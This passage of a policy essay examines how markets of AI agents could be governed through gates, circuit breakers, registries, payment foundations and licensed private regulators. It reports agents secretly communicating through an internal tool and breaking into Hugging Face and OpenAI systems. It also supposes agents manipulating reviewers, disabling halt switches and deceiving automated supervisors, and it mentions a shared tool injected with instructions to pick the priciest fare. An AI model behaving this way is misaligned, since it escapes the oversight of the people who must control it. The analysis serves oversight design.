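- Gated channels would let agents get outside information only through approved connections, and a person would check payments, messages and program code before they affected the outside world.
- Compartments would divide the market into sub-markets. An agent in a market for running code, for example, could not directly call one in a market for data, and would have to go through a slower, monitored gateway.
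- Caps would apply when an agent used too much computing power, created new agents too quickly or suddenly did much better on tests. The market would then automatically quarantine it and restrict its resources.
- Emergency controls would disable the riskiest tools, such as those that let an agent modify itself.

Some of these triggers could penalise ordinary progress. If an owner replaced an old model with a much better one, the sudden jump in test results would lead to quarantine. Advance notice of upgrades could prevent this, but someone would have to assess the notices. Like any per-agent limit, the caps also depend on reliable identity checks.

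Gates face a more basic difficulty, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. Every channel that makes an agent market useful to the outside world can also let harm or dangerous capabilities escape. For example, the connection that lets a booking agent pay a hotel could also let it send stolen money.

Human checks would narrow these channels, but people are too slow to check every transaction. If a market made a million bookings a day and each review took 30 seconds, the reviews would take about 8,300 hours a day and need more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If reviewers checked only payments above 500 euros, an agent could avoid review by splitting 5,000 euros into ten payments of 500. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that capable agents might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers, and they recommend testing different gates first in narrow markets that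 people can easily control.

Agents may also find channels that nobody thought to restrict. The economist Lynne Kiesling, writing on Knowledge Problem, describes a 2026 incident in which AI agents used an internal software tool to communicate secretly. They coordinated for about three months before anyone understood what was happening, and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. A list of approved connections would not have helped if it included the tool.

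A separate currency for agents could partly protect people's money from a crash in agent markets. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents might trade in their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money under some human supervision. A collapse in its value would not directly empty anyone's bank account. But agents would still need ordinary money to pay businesses such as hotels, so the exchange would become an important route for losses to spread, and in a panic every owner would try to use it at once.

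### Circuit breakers, step by step

Because some harm will get through, markets also need a way to stop. A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that slows or halts activity when a danger threshold is crossed. The version in *Distributional AGI Safety* would work roughly like this:

1. A program monitors danger signs, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking over a resource, or a surge of newly created tools.
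2. If a sign passes its threshold, the program raises transaction fees for the agents or sub-market responsible.
3. If that is not enough, it limits how many requests they can send.
4. In the most serious cases, it pauses all non-essential activity in the market.
5. Analysts investigate, and full trading resumes once they have identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

The gentler steps matter because a full pause can do harm. If trading stops after the traveller's payment leaves her account but before the hotel confirms, she has neither the money nor the room. A market would need to complete or reverse half-finished trades. Tomašev and colleagues want safe procedures for restarting, and point out that stopping an agent also means finding every task it has passed to others. They do not define "non-essential", a term that would need a definition long before an emergency.

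Higher fees can also backfire by driving away traders who might steady the market. For turbulent periods, the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee suggested raising both the fee for traders who take an existing offer and the rebate for those who post one. The higher rebate would encourage traders to keep posting offers. The committee intended this as a step before a trading halt, not a replacement for one, because in a severe panic traders may leave whatever the incentive.

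### The Flash Crash

American financial markets provide the best evidence on how halts work among very fast automated traders. On 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), about 14 per cent of securities fell much further than the rest, and some traded for a single penny. (The CFTC, or Commodity Futures Trading Commission, regulates futures.)

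*Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, published by the trade publication FOW, summarised the final official report on the flash crash. One fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) in 13 minutes. At one point high-frequency traders traded about 27,000 contracts within seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings, so most of this trading absorbed none of the selling.

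At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to rise, even though the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. The timing suggests that even a five-second halt can help, though one episode cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery.

The halt did not protect other markets. Over the next ten minutes, people still sold shares at absurd prices that dealers had posted as a formality and never expected to use. The New York Stock Exchange had automatically slowed trading in some falling shares, but rival venues kept trading the same shares at full speed. Some observers believed orders moved to venues with fewer buyers and made the falls worse. Others thought the slowdown gave buyers time to arrive. The CFTC and SEC left the question open in their preliminary findings.

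The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because it required the Dow Jones index to fall by 10 per cent, and after 2:30 p.m. even a fall of that size would not have stopped trading. Regulators and exchanges then introduced a five-minute pause, applied at every venue, for individual shares that moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The pause took effect only after an extreme trade, so one mistaken order could halt a share.

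The rules that replaced it from 2013 are in the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. The table also includes the SEC's powers under *Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934*.

| What is halted | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| One share | The price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| All shares | The S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 per cent in a day, before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes |
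| All shares | The S&P 500 falls 20 per cent in a day | Rest of the day |
| One security | The SEC judges that the public interest requires it | Up to 10 business days |
| All trading in shares | The SEC judges that the public interest requires it, and the President does not disapprove | Up to 90 days |

If a share has averaged 100 dollars over the past five minutes and its price band is 5 per cent, nobody can trade it below 95 or above 105 dollars. This blocks extreme trades before they happen. Central data processors calculate the bands (Federal Register, 2014), and every venue trading the shares must enforce them (Federal Register, 2017). Competing exchanges with separate owners can therefore coordinate a halt without one company running the whole market.

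A halt requires someone who can bind every venue. If one agent marketplace paused while the others stayed open, its agents could move to the others in a fraction of a second and take the problem with them. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020) describes powers to suspend trading that belong to the SEC, the CFTC and the exchanges they regulate. No comparable set of authorities covers marketplaces spread over several countries and blockchains.

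The American rules also sensibly require higher authority for halts that can do more damage. Short halts start automatically under published formulas, a regulator can stop trading in one security for days, and a long closure of the whole market can go ahead only if the President does not object. A market for agents could do the same, letting a program slow one sub-market for seconds but allowing only an accountable body to shut the whole market for a week.

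The hidden triggers that Tomašev and colleagues favour for monitoring may not suit halts. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee thought that the lack of clear stopping points in 2010 had added to traders' uncertainty, which led some to withdraw and others to sell. A market could publish the conditions that halt trading while keeping secret those that prompt an investigation.

### Electricity markets with a hard limit

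Engineers have already built markets in which devices trade freely within a central limit. In transactive energy, thermostats, water heaters and batteries bid for electricity on their owners' behalf. *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (2017) sets out how a limit enters the price, and a simple version works as follows:

1. The grid operator sets the most power that a local line can carry.
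2. Every few minutes, each device states how much it will pay, according to its owner's preference for comfort or savings.
3. If demand at the ordinary price fits within the limit, that price applies.
4. If it does not, the price rises until demand equals the limit, and devices with lower bids wait.

For example, suppose a line can carry 1,000 kilowatts, but devices would draw 1,200 at the ordinary price of 10 cents. Water heaters that use 200 kilowatts bid no more than 14 cents, and everything else bids higher. A price just above 14 cents keeps the line within its limit. The operator can find that price from the bids, without guessing the fee or knowing who can wait for hot water.

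The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tested such a market for a year in Washington and Oregon, with more than 100 homes, a commercial building and municipal water pumps. PNNL reports that the market cut peak demand by 15 per cent over the year, and by up to 50 per cent for as long as three days. PNNL's official report, *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects; Part I. Olympic Peninsula Project*, concluded that price was an effective way to control congestion. According to Kiesling on Knowledge Problem, the line's limit varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts, and households on the five-minute price saved 27 per cent on their bills.

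These results come from people who ran or developed the system. Households took little risk because none could pay more than its usual bill, whereas a real market might lose participants after its first expensive week. White (2015) reported that a larger five-year trial in the same region also found possible savings, but that its leaders concluded the technology needed more development before wide use.

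Devices that all respond to one price can also start switching on and off together, a problem the 2017 analysis examines. This resembles the herding of identical AI agents, which a price alone may make worse. As a separate safeguard, some appliances in the PNNL work could sense that the grid was becoming unstable and delay non-essential use for up to three minutes on their own. Agents could have a similar safeguard, which would react faster than an auction held every five minutes.

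Kiesling recommends transactive energy as a precedent for governing AI, partly because its operators can revise the rules as conditions change. The precedent is strongest for resources with a measurable capacity, such as computing power, database space or requests to a server. An operator could cap the use of these resources and let agents bid for shares. Engineers can calculate how many kilowatts a line will carry before it overheats, but there is no such calculation yet for how many new agents a market can absorb before they become dangerous, so caps on creating agents would have to begin as cautious guesses.

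## Who controls the enforcement infrastructure

Whoever runs the registry, the shared log and the halt switch can also use them against honest traders. If control of one market's enforcer were worth 1 million euros to a cheat and corrupting its staff cost 2 million, capturing it would not be worthwhile. If one enforcer served ten such markets, control would be worth 10 million, and capture would pay unless the staff cost at least five times as much to corrupt. A large enforcer may well manage this, because it can afford better security than ten small ones, but its defences have to keep up with the value of everything it controls.

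### Four kinds of capture

The captor could be the company that operates the enforcer, a large participant, a government, or the agents themselves. Each could misuse the same tools in different ways:

| Captor | Registry | Log | Halt switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Delay or refuse rivals of its own agents | Read rivals' prices and bargaining limits | Pause a rival on its busiest day |
| Large participant | Press for entry rules that small firms cannot afford | Find out which competitors are cutting prices | Press for triggers that mostly catch newcomers |
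| Government | Strike off critics or foreign firms | See who bought what, and where they travelled | Shut down trade in a rebellious region |
| Agents | Register copies under false owners | Leave out or falsify their own actions | Disable it, or use it on whoever might stop them |

The operator of the enforcement infrastructure already controls it, so it can abuse that control without corrupting anyone else. The temptation to do so is greatest if the operator also trades in the market. For example, a registry company with its own booking agent could approve that agent in a day and take three weeks to approve a competitor's.

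Large participants are more likely to exert control by influencing the rules. A compulsory bond of 250,000 euros, for example, would remove most small competitors, but it would also look like a safety measure, and might be one, so capture by participants is hard to prove.

A government can order an operator to cooperate. It could then use a log meant for tracing fraud to find out who booked a room near a demonstration. American law lets the President block a long closure of the stock market, which restrains an overeager regulator but does little if the President and the regulator both want the closure.

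Capture by agents is more speculative. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on the agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, points out that the models themselves never left OpenAI's computers, so somebody could have cut the power as a last resort. The essay predicts "self-sovereign" agents (a term from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song) that would pay for their own computing and spread copies across several providers. A market's halt switch could freeze such an agent's account but not stop the agent. The incident shows that agents can get past some controls, but the escaped agents did not try to copy themselves, so it does not show that agents will seek this kind of independence.

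Agents might also influence an enforcer without breaking into anything, because the enforcer may itself be an AI system. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue that AI agents increasingly act as institutions and participants at the same time. They want democratic control over such systems, but also want supervision to become continuous and automated because people cannot keep up with machines. Automating supervision makes democratic control harder, because each automated supervisor is another system that an agent could deceive, and a supervisor that runs on the same model as the trading agents may share their blind spots.

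### Hurwicz on guarding the guardians

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz asked whether anyone can control an enforcer. The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over unfaithful wives because nobody could trust the guards. If every guard needs another guard, the result is an infinite regress.

Economists usually describe a market as a game with a list of permitted moves and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. Some concluded that such an outcome enforces itself. Hurwicz disagreed, because players can also make moves that are not on the list, such as lying or stealing. He called the game with all feasible moves, legal and illegal, the "true game". Enforcement succeeds if the real consequences in the true game make illegal moves less attractive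 than legal ones. Hurwicz counted the guardians as players too, so the designer has to include the bribes they might be offered and their reasons to refuse them.

Suppose a registry clerk could earn 10,000 euros by restoring a banned agent. An auditor would catch her one time in five, and dismissal would cost her 60,000 euros. Her expected loss is 12,000, so she refuses. But if the auditor did catch her, she would gain by paying him anything up to 60,000 to keep quiet. He can be relied on to report her only if reporting earns him more than that, perhaps through a promotion worth 70,000. His own interest would then stop him from taking the bribe, so nobody would need to watch him for bribery. But the promotion would also give him a reason to invent offences, so somebody would still have to check his accusations.

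Hurwicz gave a similar example from life. Inspectors at an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until judicial officials set up a sting operation that led to prosecutions. The officials probably acted out of ambition, since the case advanced their careers. He also described other ways to end the chain:

- Some enforcement is purely physical, like the spikes that slash a car's tyres at the wrong exit of a car park.
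- Some people, whom he called "intervenors", have both the integrity to obey the rules and the power to discipline lower guardians.
- Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption, and so act as the highest guardians.
- Guards can watch one another in a circle: the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third.

Hurwicz claimed only that enforcement is sometimes possible, and his example of failure was Prohibition. A circle of three guards who watch one another works only if being watched keeps them honest. If one company pays all three, or if they can profitably share a bribe, the circle is no better than a single guard. Voting requires a reliable count of eligible voters, which is difficult to get where one owner can register a thousand agents.

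### Who runs the protocols and the name registry

Most agent markets do not yet have a central enforcer, but companies and foundations already control some of the places where one could operate. The main communication standards are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created to connect models with tools and databases, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents pass work to one another. In August 2026 Google transferred A2A to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already managed MCP, according to Under30CEO's *AI Agent Interoperability Gets a Neutral Home at Last* (2026). The foundation's top-tier members include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By October it had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

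These companies also supply many of the models and much of the computing power that agents use, so managers can still have a stake in the result even when management is neutral. But a protocol gives its steward little control, because the steward cannot stop two agents from exchanging messages in the published format. A captured steward could do subtler damage, for example by rejecting a feature that would let buyers identify an agent's owner.

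A registry gives its managers more direct power over individual agents. The Agent Name Service (ANS), which moved to the Linux Foundation in November 2026, links each agent to its operator's internet domain. The operator proves that it controls the domain, receives certificates for the agent, and appears in a public log. Anyone who deals with the agent can check whether its registration is still valid. According to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, people from GoDaddy hold three of the five seats on the steering committee. The project must hold an election within a year, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats.

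GoDaddy therefore has a majority while the committee is likely to make its most important early decisions. If the committee still has five seats after the election, no company will be able to hold more than two. Until then, the public log offers some protection because outsiders can see whom the service has registered. ANS also lets each business decide what a verified agent may do, so a captured registry could misidentify agents but could not make a hotel accept a booking.

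### Who runs the payments

Under the x402 payment protocol, a server replies to a request with a price, and the buyer's program signs a payment and resends the request without a person approving the purchase. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, created the protocol and handed it to the new x402 Foundation, which began work in July 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026) listed 40 members of the new foundation, 17 of them in the "premier" tier, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Google and Stripe. Each premier member has a representative on the governing board, which handles marketing, business oversight and the budget, according to EconoTimes' *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation* (2026). So a seat gives a company influence over the foundation but no power to block payments.

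The amount of money that moves through x402 is hard to determine. Assodigitale's *Nasce la x402 Foundation* gives figures from the protocol's own website, which differ greatly from those in Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) and Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

| Source of the count | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402's website | 30 days to July 2026 | about 75 million | about $24 million |
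| Bitquery, five blockchains | August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |
| Visa, adjusted volume | Since May 2025 | 109.6 million | about $15 million |

Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, counted every payment that used the same signing method, whether or not an AI agent was involved. One service that moves money between blockchains accounted for 88 per cent of the value, and without it the total was 317 million dollars. Even the highest figure is a tiny fraction of the 14.2 trillion dollars that Visa processed in its 2025 financial year, according to Assodigitale.

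The card companies are also preparing for other outcomes. Visa contributed to a competing system, the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe built with Tempo. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox* reports that American Express now covers eligible charges caused by an agent's mistake. A company that pays for mistakes has a good reason to choose which agents it covers, and shoppers may avoid the rest. Card companies could therefore become gatekeepers without formal authority over the market.

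### Who lets agents into the shops

Online retailers have the strongest control, because an agent they shut out cannot buy from them. MEEDIA's *KI-Agenten* (2026) describes an analysis of the public files in which 79 large American retailers state which automated visitors they admit. Amazon blocked 20 of 24 well-known AI agents. Sixteen retailers expressly allowed at least one agent, up from six in 2025 and one in 2024. NDTV Profit reports that Walmart and Sephora admit selected shopping tools, while Gap and Coach let agents browse but not buy.

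Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency, after asking Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon also has a commercial motive. It offers its own shopping agent, and its advertising revenue for the year is expected to be nearly $84 billion (The Daily Upside, *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?*). Merchants pay for prominent places in search results, which are worth much less if an agent does the searching. Perplexity, an AI company that Amazon sued over its shopping agent, said that agents "don't have eyeballs" (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*).

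The security concerns do have some basis. NDTV Profit describes a Visa study of 22 models in which shopping agents failed in about 43 per cent of test runs, and more than half of the failures involved buying something that did not meet the customer's requirements. JPMorgan Chase has also restricted outside agents on customer accounts for security reasons. But Amazon's chief executive has said the company might work with outside agents if the parties agree on commercial terms. Since a commercial agreement would not in itself make an agent safe, at least some of the exclusions appear to be a bargaining position.

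American courts have limited Amazon's use of anti-hacking laws to keep AI agents off its site. On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order that had blocked Perplexity's agent. The court found that when a customer tells the agent to act, the customer is accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under those laws, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court left its ruling in place in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. But the ruling did not require Amazon to admit any agent, and Amazon blocked Muse in September.

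### Whether blockchains remove the centre

A service built on a blockchain can be highly concentrated, even though supporters of blockchains often argue that a ledger run by many independent computers leaves no centre to capture. According to Bitquery's data, 20 accounts relayed nine out of ten x402-type payments in August 2026 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built. All 20 had received their funds from the same account in matching instalments, so they almost certainly belong to one operator, whom Bitquery could not identify.

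A relay receives a payment that the buyer has already signed, records it on the blockchain and pays the network fee. It cannot change the amount, but it can delay or refuse to deliver the payment. Anyone may run a relay, so the 74,942 sellers that depend on this one could eventually switch. If its private owner shut it down without warning, though, most of the trade would stop until the sellers switched. The owner has published no criteria for a shutdown, and there is no way to appeal one.

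Concentration varies between blockchains. On one day in August, more than 15,000 accounts paid the fees for small payments on Solana, and no seller received more than 5.4 per cent of the payments. Bitquery is less certain what these payments were, because Solana marks them less clearly. Most x402 payments also use USDC, a digital dollar issued by the company Circle, so traders depend on Circle however many computers maintain the ledger.

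If each registered agent has a vote on the rules, whoever registers the most agents wins. On Ethereum's ERC-8004 registry, the top 1 per cent of accounts would already have a majority. The usual alternative is one vote per digital token, which makes fake identities useless but lets people buy control.

Suppose a market's voting tokens are worth 10 million euros in total, and the holders of only a fifth of them usually vote. Somebody who bought slightly more than 2 million euros' worth from non-voters could outvote the usual voters. If this gave the buyer control over 5 million euros in bonds, the purchase would be profitable even if the tokens became worthless. A waiting period before buyers could vote with newly bought tokens would give honest holders time to respond, but it would help only if enough of them were paying attention.

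Decentralising the ledger also does not reduce dependence on a few model suppliers. If most agents in a market run on three companies' models, any of the three could stop a large share of trade by closing accounts, or use a single update to change how the agents running on its model bargain. An owner can reduce this risk by keeping a second model ready, but must then test both. Open-weight models, which owners can run on their own computers, offer more protection because the developer cannot withdraw downloaded copies.

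### Steering an honest regulator

Participants may be able to influence an enforcer that nobody has captured. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, studied a regulator that honestly picks the fairest rules. Two people, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to bargain for them. The regulator decides what the two sides know about each other, whether they can send free-form messages, and how many rounds they have. One of the paper's examples works as follows:

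1. Four models are available. Under the fairest rules, Alice earns 0.49 and Bob 0.50, and the fairness score is 1.00.
2. Alice releases a fifth model, which both may use. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976.
3. The regulator switches to other rules, under which fairness is 0.990.
4. Under the new rules neither side uses the fifth model, but Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

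Alice gains from a model that nobody uses, because the regulator changed the rules to prevent its use. Shapira and colleagues call this the "poisoned apple" effect. Bob loses 8 per cent of his earnings, while the regulator's score falls by only 1 per cent. An official who watched only the score might not notice a problem.

To find out how common the effect is, the researchers reused records of 80,100 simulated games between 13 language models, which other work had produced for a different purpose. They treated adding a model to a smaller set as a release, and calculated what the two sides would choose after each of more than 50,000 releases. Many releases helped one side and hurt the other. In some settings, up to about three in ten of these cases were poisoned apples.

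Letting the regulator ban one model made the problem worse in every setting. In bargaining games with a fairness goal, the rate rose from 25.0 to 40.6 per cent. Releasing a model could now change which model the regulator banned as well as which rules it chose, and the regulator's best response was often not to ban the new model. The rate eventually fell when the regulator could ban many models.

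These results show that the effect is possible with real models, but not that anyone has used it. The study did not test whether a developer could predict the regulator's response well enough to profit, and it left out markets with many traders. A real regulator would not rewrite its rules after every release, but after 43 to 53 per cent of releases the old rules were no longer the best by the regulator's own measure. A regulator could at least calculate who gains from a proposed change before adopting it. If whoever gains also released the model, the regulator could ask for evidence that the threat is real.

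### Separating powers

Constitutions commonly protect against capture by giving different bodies the power to make rules, enforce them and judge disputes. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, applies this to AI agents. Ruan's complaint is that current systems let one agent plan a task, carry it out and assess its own work. His design has three branches:

- A legislative branch sets the task's limits in automatic contracts that nobody can alter.
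- An executive branch performs the task inside protected hardware that can prove which program it ran.
- A judicial branch checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step, and refers disputes to a collective court.

For the Lisbon booking, one body would write the rule against false confirmations, a second would run the payment system, and a third would decide whether the booking agent had broken the rule. Anyone trying to convict an innocent firm would have to control several bodies. Suppose a suspension requires all three to agree, and each has an independent one in ten chance of being corrupt. The chance that all three are corrupt is then one in a thousand, compared with one in ten for a single enforcer. But one corrupt body is enough to protect a guilty firm, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

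Separation therefore makes power harder to abuse but also makes its proper use easier to block. It also slows enforcement, which matters in an emergency. A market could let one body order a halt of a few minutes and require the others to approve any extension. Someone who captured that body could then cause short disruptions but could not shut down a competitor permanently.

Ruan's three branches may not be as independent as they appear, because they share one blockchain and one set of records, and someone who controlled that blockchain could affect all three. His design also lets a political institution update the rules for the whole system, which would make that institution an obvious target. The paper works through an example of international payments but does not test the design in a market. Ruan belongs to a foundation that promotes the blockchain and its token.

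### Rules, concentration and the right to leave

A rulebook that nobody can alter protects traders from secret changes but also preserves mistakes. A better compromise is to allow changes after 30 days' public notice, so that firms could object or leave before a new rule took effect. But if a loophole was costing traders 20,000 euros a day, the delay would cost them 600,000. A market might reasonably allow immediate emergency changes that expire after a few days unless a second body confirms them.

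Limits on concentration restrict the companies that might capture the enforcer, rather than the enforcer itself. ANS limits each company's seats, while Ruan proposes a tax that rises with an agent's dominance. Suppose a market has sales of 10 million euros a year, and sellers pay 20 per cent on any sales above a tenth of that total. A firm with 40 per cent of sales would pay 600,000 euros, but if it split into four equal firms, they would pay nothing. The tax therefore needs a registry that identifies the real owners, so it depends on the infrastructure it is meant to protect from capture. The tax also penalises firms that grew large by serving customers well.

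The right to leave limits what an operator can gain from abusing its position. If a booking firm's good record earns it an extra 50,000 euros a year and the firm would lose that record by leaving, the operator can raise its fees by almost that much before the firm goes elsewhere. If the firm can take the record with it, the operator can raise fees only up to the cost of moving. The record must include penalties as well as praise, or dishonest firms would gain the most from moving.

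Parts of the technology for this exist. In August, the Linux Foundation (2026) took over TRACE, a specification that AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two other organisations developed. It uses protected hardware to produce a signed record of which software an agent ran, which policies applied and which tools it used. The record remains valid when the agent moves to another provider. It proves what a program did but doesn't show whether the customer was satisfied, and relying on it requires trust in the hardware makers. A new marketplace would also have to accept the record, and an established one has little reason to help its customers leave.

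Being able to leave a platform doesn't help if every alternative is closed or the harm has already happened elsewhere. Baronchelli argues that a few platforms are likely to each govern their own agents strictly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them, rather than a single sovereign or free competition emerging. He would give different powers to different institutions, as human markets do. The retailers' conflicting policies fit his forecast. If Amazon excludes a shopper's agent, she can go to Walmart, but if agents from two platforms together cause her a loss, each platform can blame the other. Baronchelli would judge any arrangement by whether she can reach someone with the authority to remedy the loss.

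## Dividing oversight among firms, private auditors and governments

The more organisations run the agents that caused a loss, the harder it is to find someone who can remedy it. In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two agents have in common:

- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent.
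- Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under one agreed set of rules.
- In open environments, nobody governs the whole. Any order comes from polycentric governance, in which independent bodies govern overlapping parts and participants adopt their standards voluntarily.

### One faulty instruction in three tiers

In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a contractor asks her company's chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain English, without specifying her departure airport or which class she may fly. The booking agent treats her as an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

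If the company owns both agents, it can stop this error at several points. It can replace the plain-English message with a form that halts the booking when a field is empty, check the itinerary against the original request, or shut down either agent. The form alone would prevent many errors, since Reid and colleagues cite a study that traced about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents.

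Even full authority helps only if someone uses it in time. In 2025, several agents were planning an event in the AI Village, a public experiment with a single operator. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent then created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

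Suppose the booking agent belongs to a travel agency, and the agency and the company trade on the same marketplace. The company can still shut down its chatbot, but it cannot inspect or rewrite the agency's agent. The marketplace can require every booking to use the form. It also has to define the words on the form, because "authorised" may mean "approved for payment" to one firm and "approved for a quote" to the other. Once the agency has bought the ticket, the company cannot cancel it alone, so Reid and colleagues suggest a waiting period before a deal becomes final. To trace the error, an investigator would need both firms' logs, and each firm would have to sign its own part so that it could not change its account later.

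Other industries already use federated governance. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, which work together under international rules. In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Federated trade between agents is less advanced. Agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people still represent the suppliers.

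If the chatbot finds its booking agent on the open internet, nobody can require both agents to use a form. The company can limit what its chatbot may spend and treat every incoming message as a possible attack, but it cannot stop the booking agent from misleading others. The faulty instruction might also come from a shared tool, such as a flight search containing an instruction for agents to choose the most expensive fare. The tool's publisher could correct it and the directory could remove it from its listings, but neither could recall instructions that agents had already passed on.

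| | One organisation | Agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can prevent the error | The company | Each firm, and the marketplace through its rules | Each firm, for its own agent only |
| Who can stop it spreading | The company | The marketplace | Nobody, unless many operators act together |
| Who can trace it | The company | An investigator with both firms' logs | Participants that share an identity standard |
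| Who can undo the purchase | The company, before it pays an outsider | The marketplace, under its dispute rules | The seller, if it agrees, or a court that can reach it |

Polycentric governance is beginning to appear in payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer each see that an agent made a purchase, so any of the three can question it. Systems for verifying agents' identities are less developed. Reid and colleagues compare the problem with the one Let's Encrypt solved for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. Technical standards for agents' credentials exist, but there is no comparably trusted issuer.

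A firm can also drop into a weaker tier without deciding to. It may build a help desk for human customers, some of whom then send agents. Or another agent may persuade the firm's agent to move a conversation to an outside messaging service, where the marketplace's rules do not apply.

### Private regulators with a government licence

Someone outside the firms has to enforce rules that no firm can enforce alone, and governments may lack the engineers to do it. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that legislatures and agencies cannot turn legal requirements into technical ones fast enough. Leaving the job to industry creates a different problem, because companies then make decisions about fairness and acceptable risk that voters should control. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. The two had first proposed their solution in *Regulatory Markets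 for AI Safety* (2020). It works as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome. For booking agents, it might be no more than one false confirmation in 10,000 bookings.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profit organisations, apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every firm in the industry must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later.
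4. The regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the firm and can fine it.
5. The government audits the results, and suspends or revokes the licences of regulators that miss the target.

One private regulator might read booking agents' logs automatically, while another might make test purchases. Hadfield and Clark want these regulators to compete on cost and convenience, with a government licence guaranteeing their quality. The government would then have to supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 firms. The regulators would have continuing power over the firms, whereas a safety certificate usually records that an agent passed a test.

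Regulators might compete by being lenient, as might private examiners who certify agents. Hadfield and Clark accept this danger, and also see a core risk that governments will fail to invest in oversight. They give two historical examples of weak oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator relied on intermediaries that it lacked the money to supervise properly.

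Competition among regulators could also be too weak. If only two or three firms build a certain kind of agent, they cannot support several regulators, and a regulator without rivals has little reason to improve. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting regulators' market share and making it easy for firms to switch. Easy switching keeps regulators from becoming complacent, but it also helps firms leave strict ones, so the system depends on the government revoking the licences of regulators that are too lax.

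### Which payments keep regulators vigilant

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model to study how a government should pay private regulators. Each regulator chooses to be careful or careless. Careful regulators catch 60 per cent of unsafe firms and careless ones catch none, but being careful costs 1 unit more. Firms racing to develop AI see whether their regulator is careful before they decide whether to be safe. Some firms are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only under a careful regulator.

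The government can pay a bounty for each unsafe firm that the regulator catches. Alternatively, it can pay every regulator in advance and take the money back from those that miss a violation. With a payment of 1.2, the model gives regulators these profits:

| Firms' behaviour | Bounty: careful regulator | Bounty: careless regulator | Refundable payment: careful regulator | Refundable payment: careless regulator |
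|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last row shows why bounties fail. A careful regulator deters every violation, so it collects no bounty, however large, and loses the cost of its work. With the refundable payment, the same regulator keeps the money because its firms behave well.

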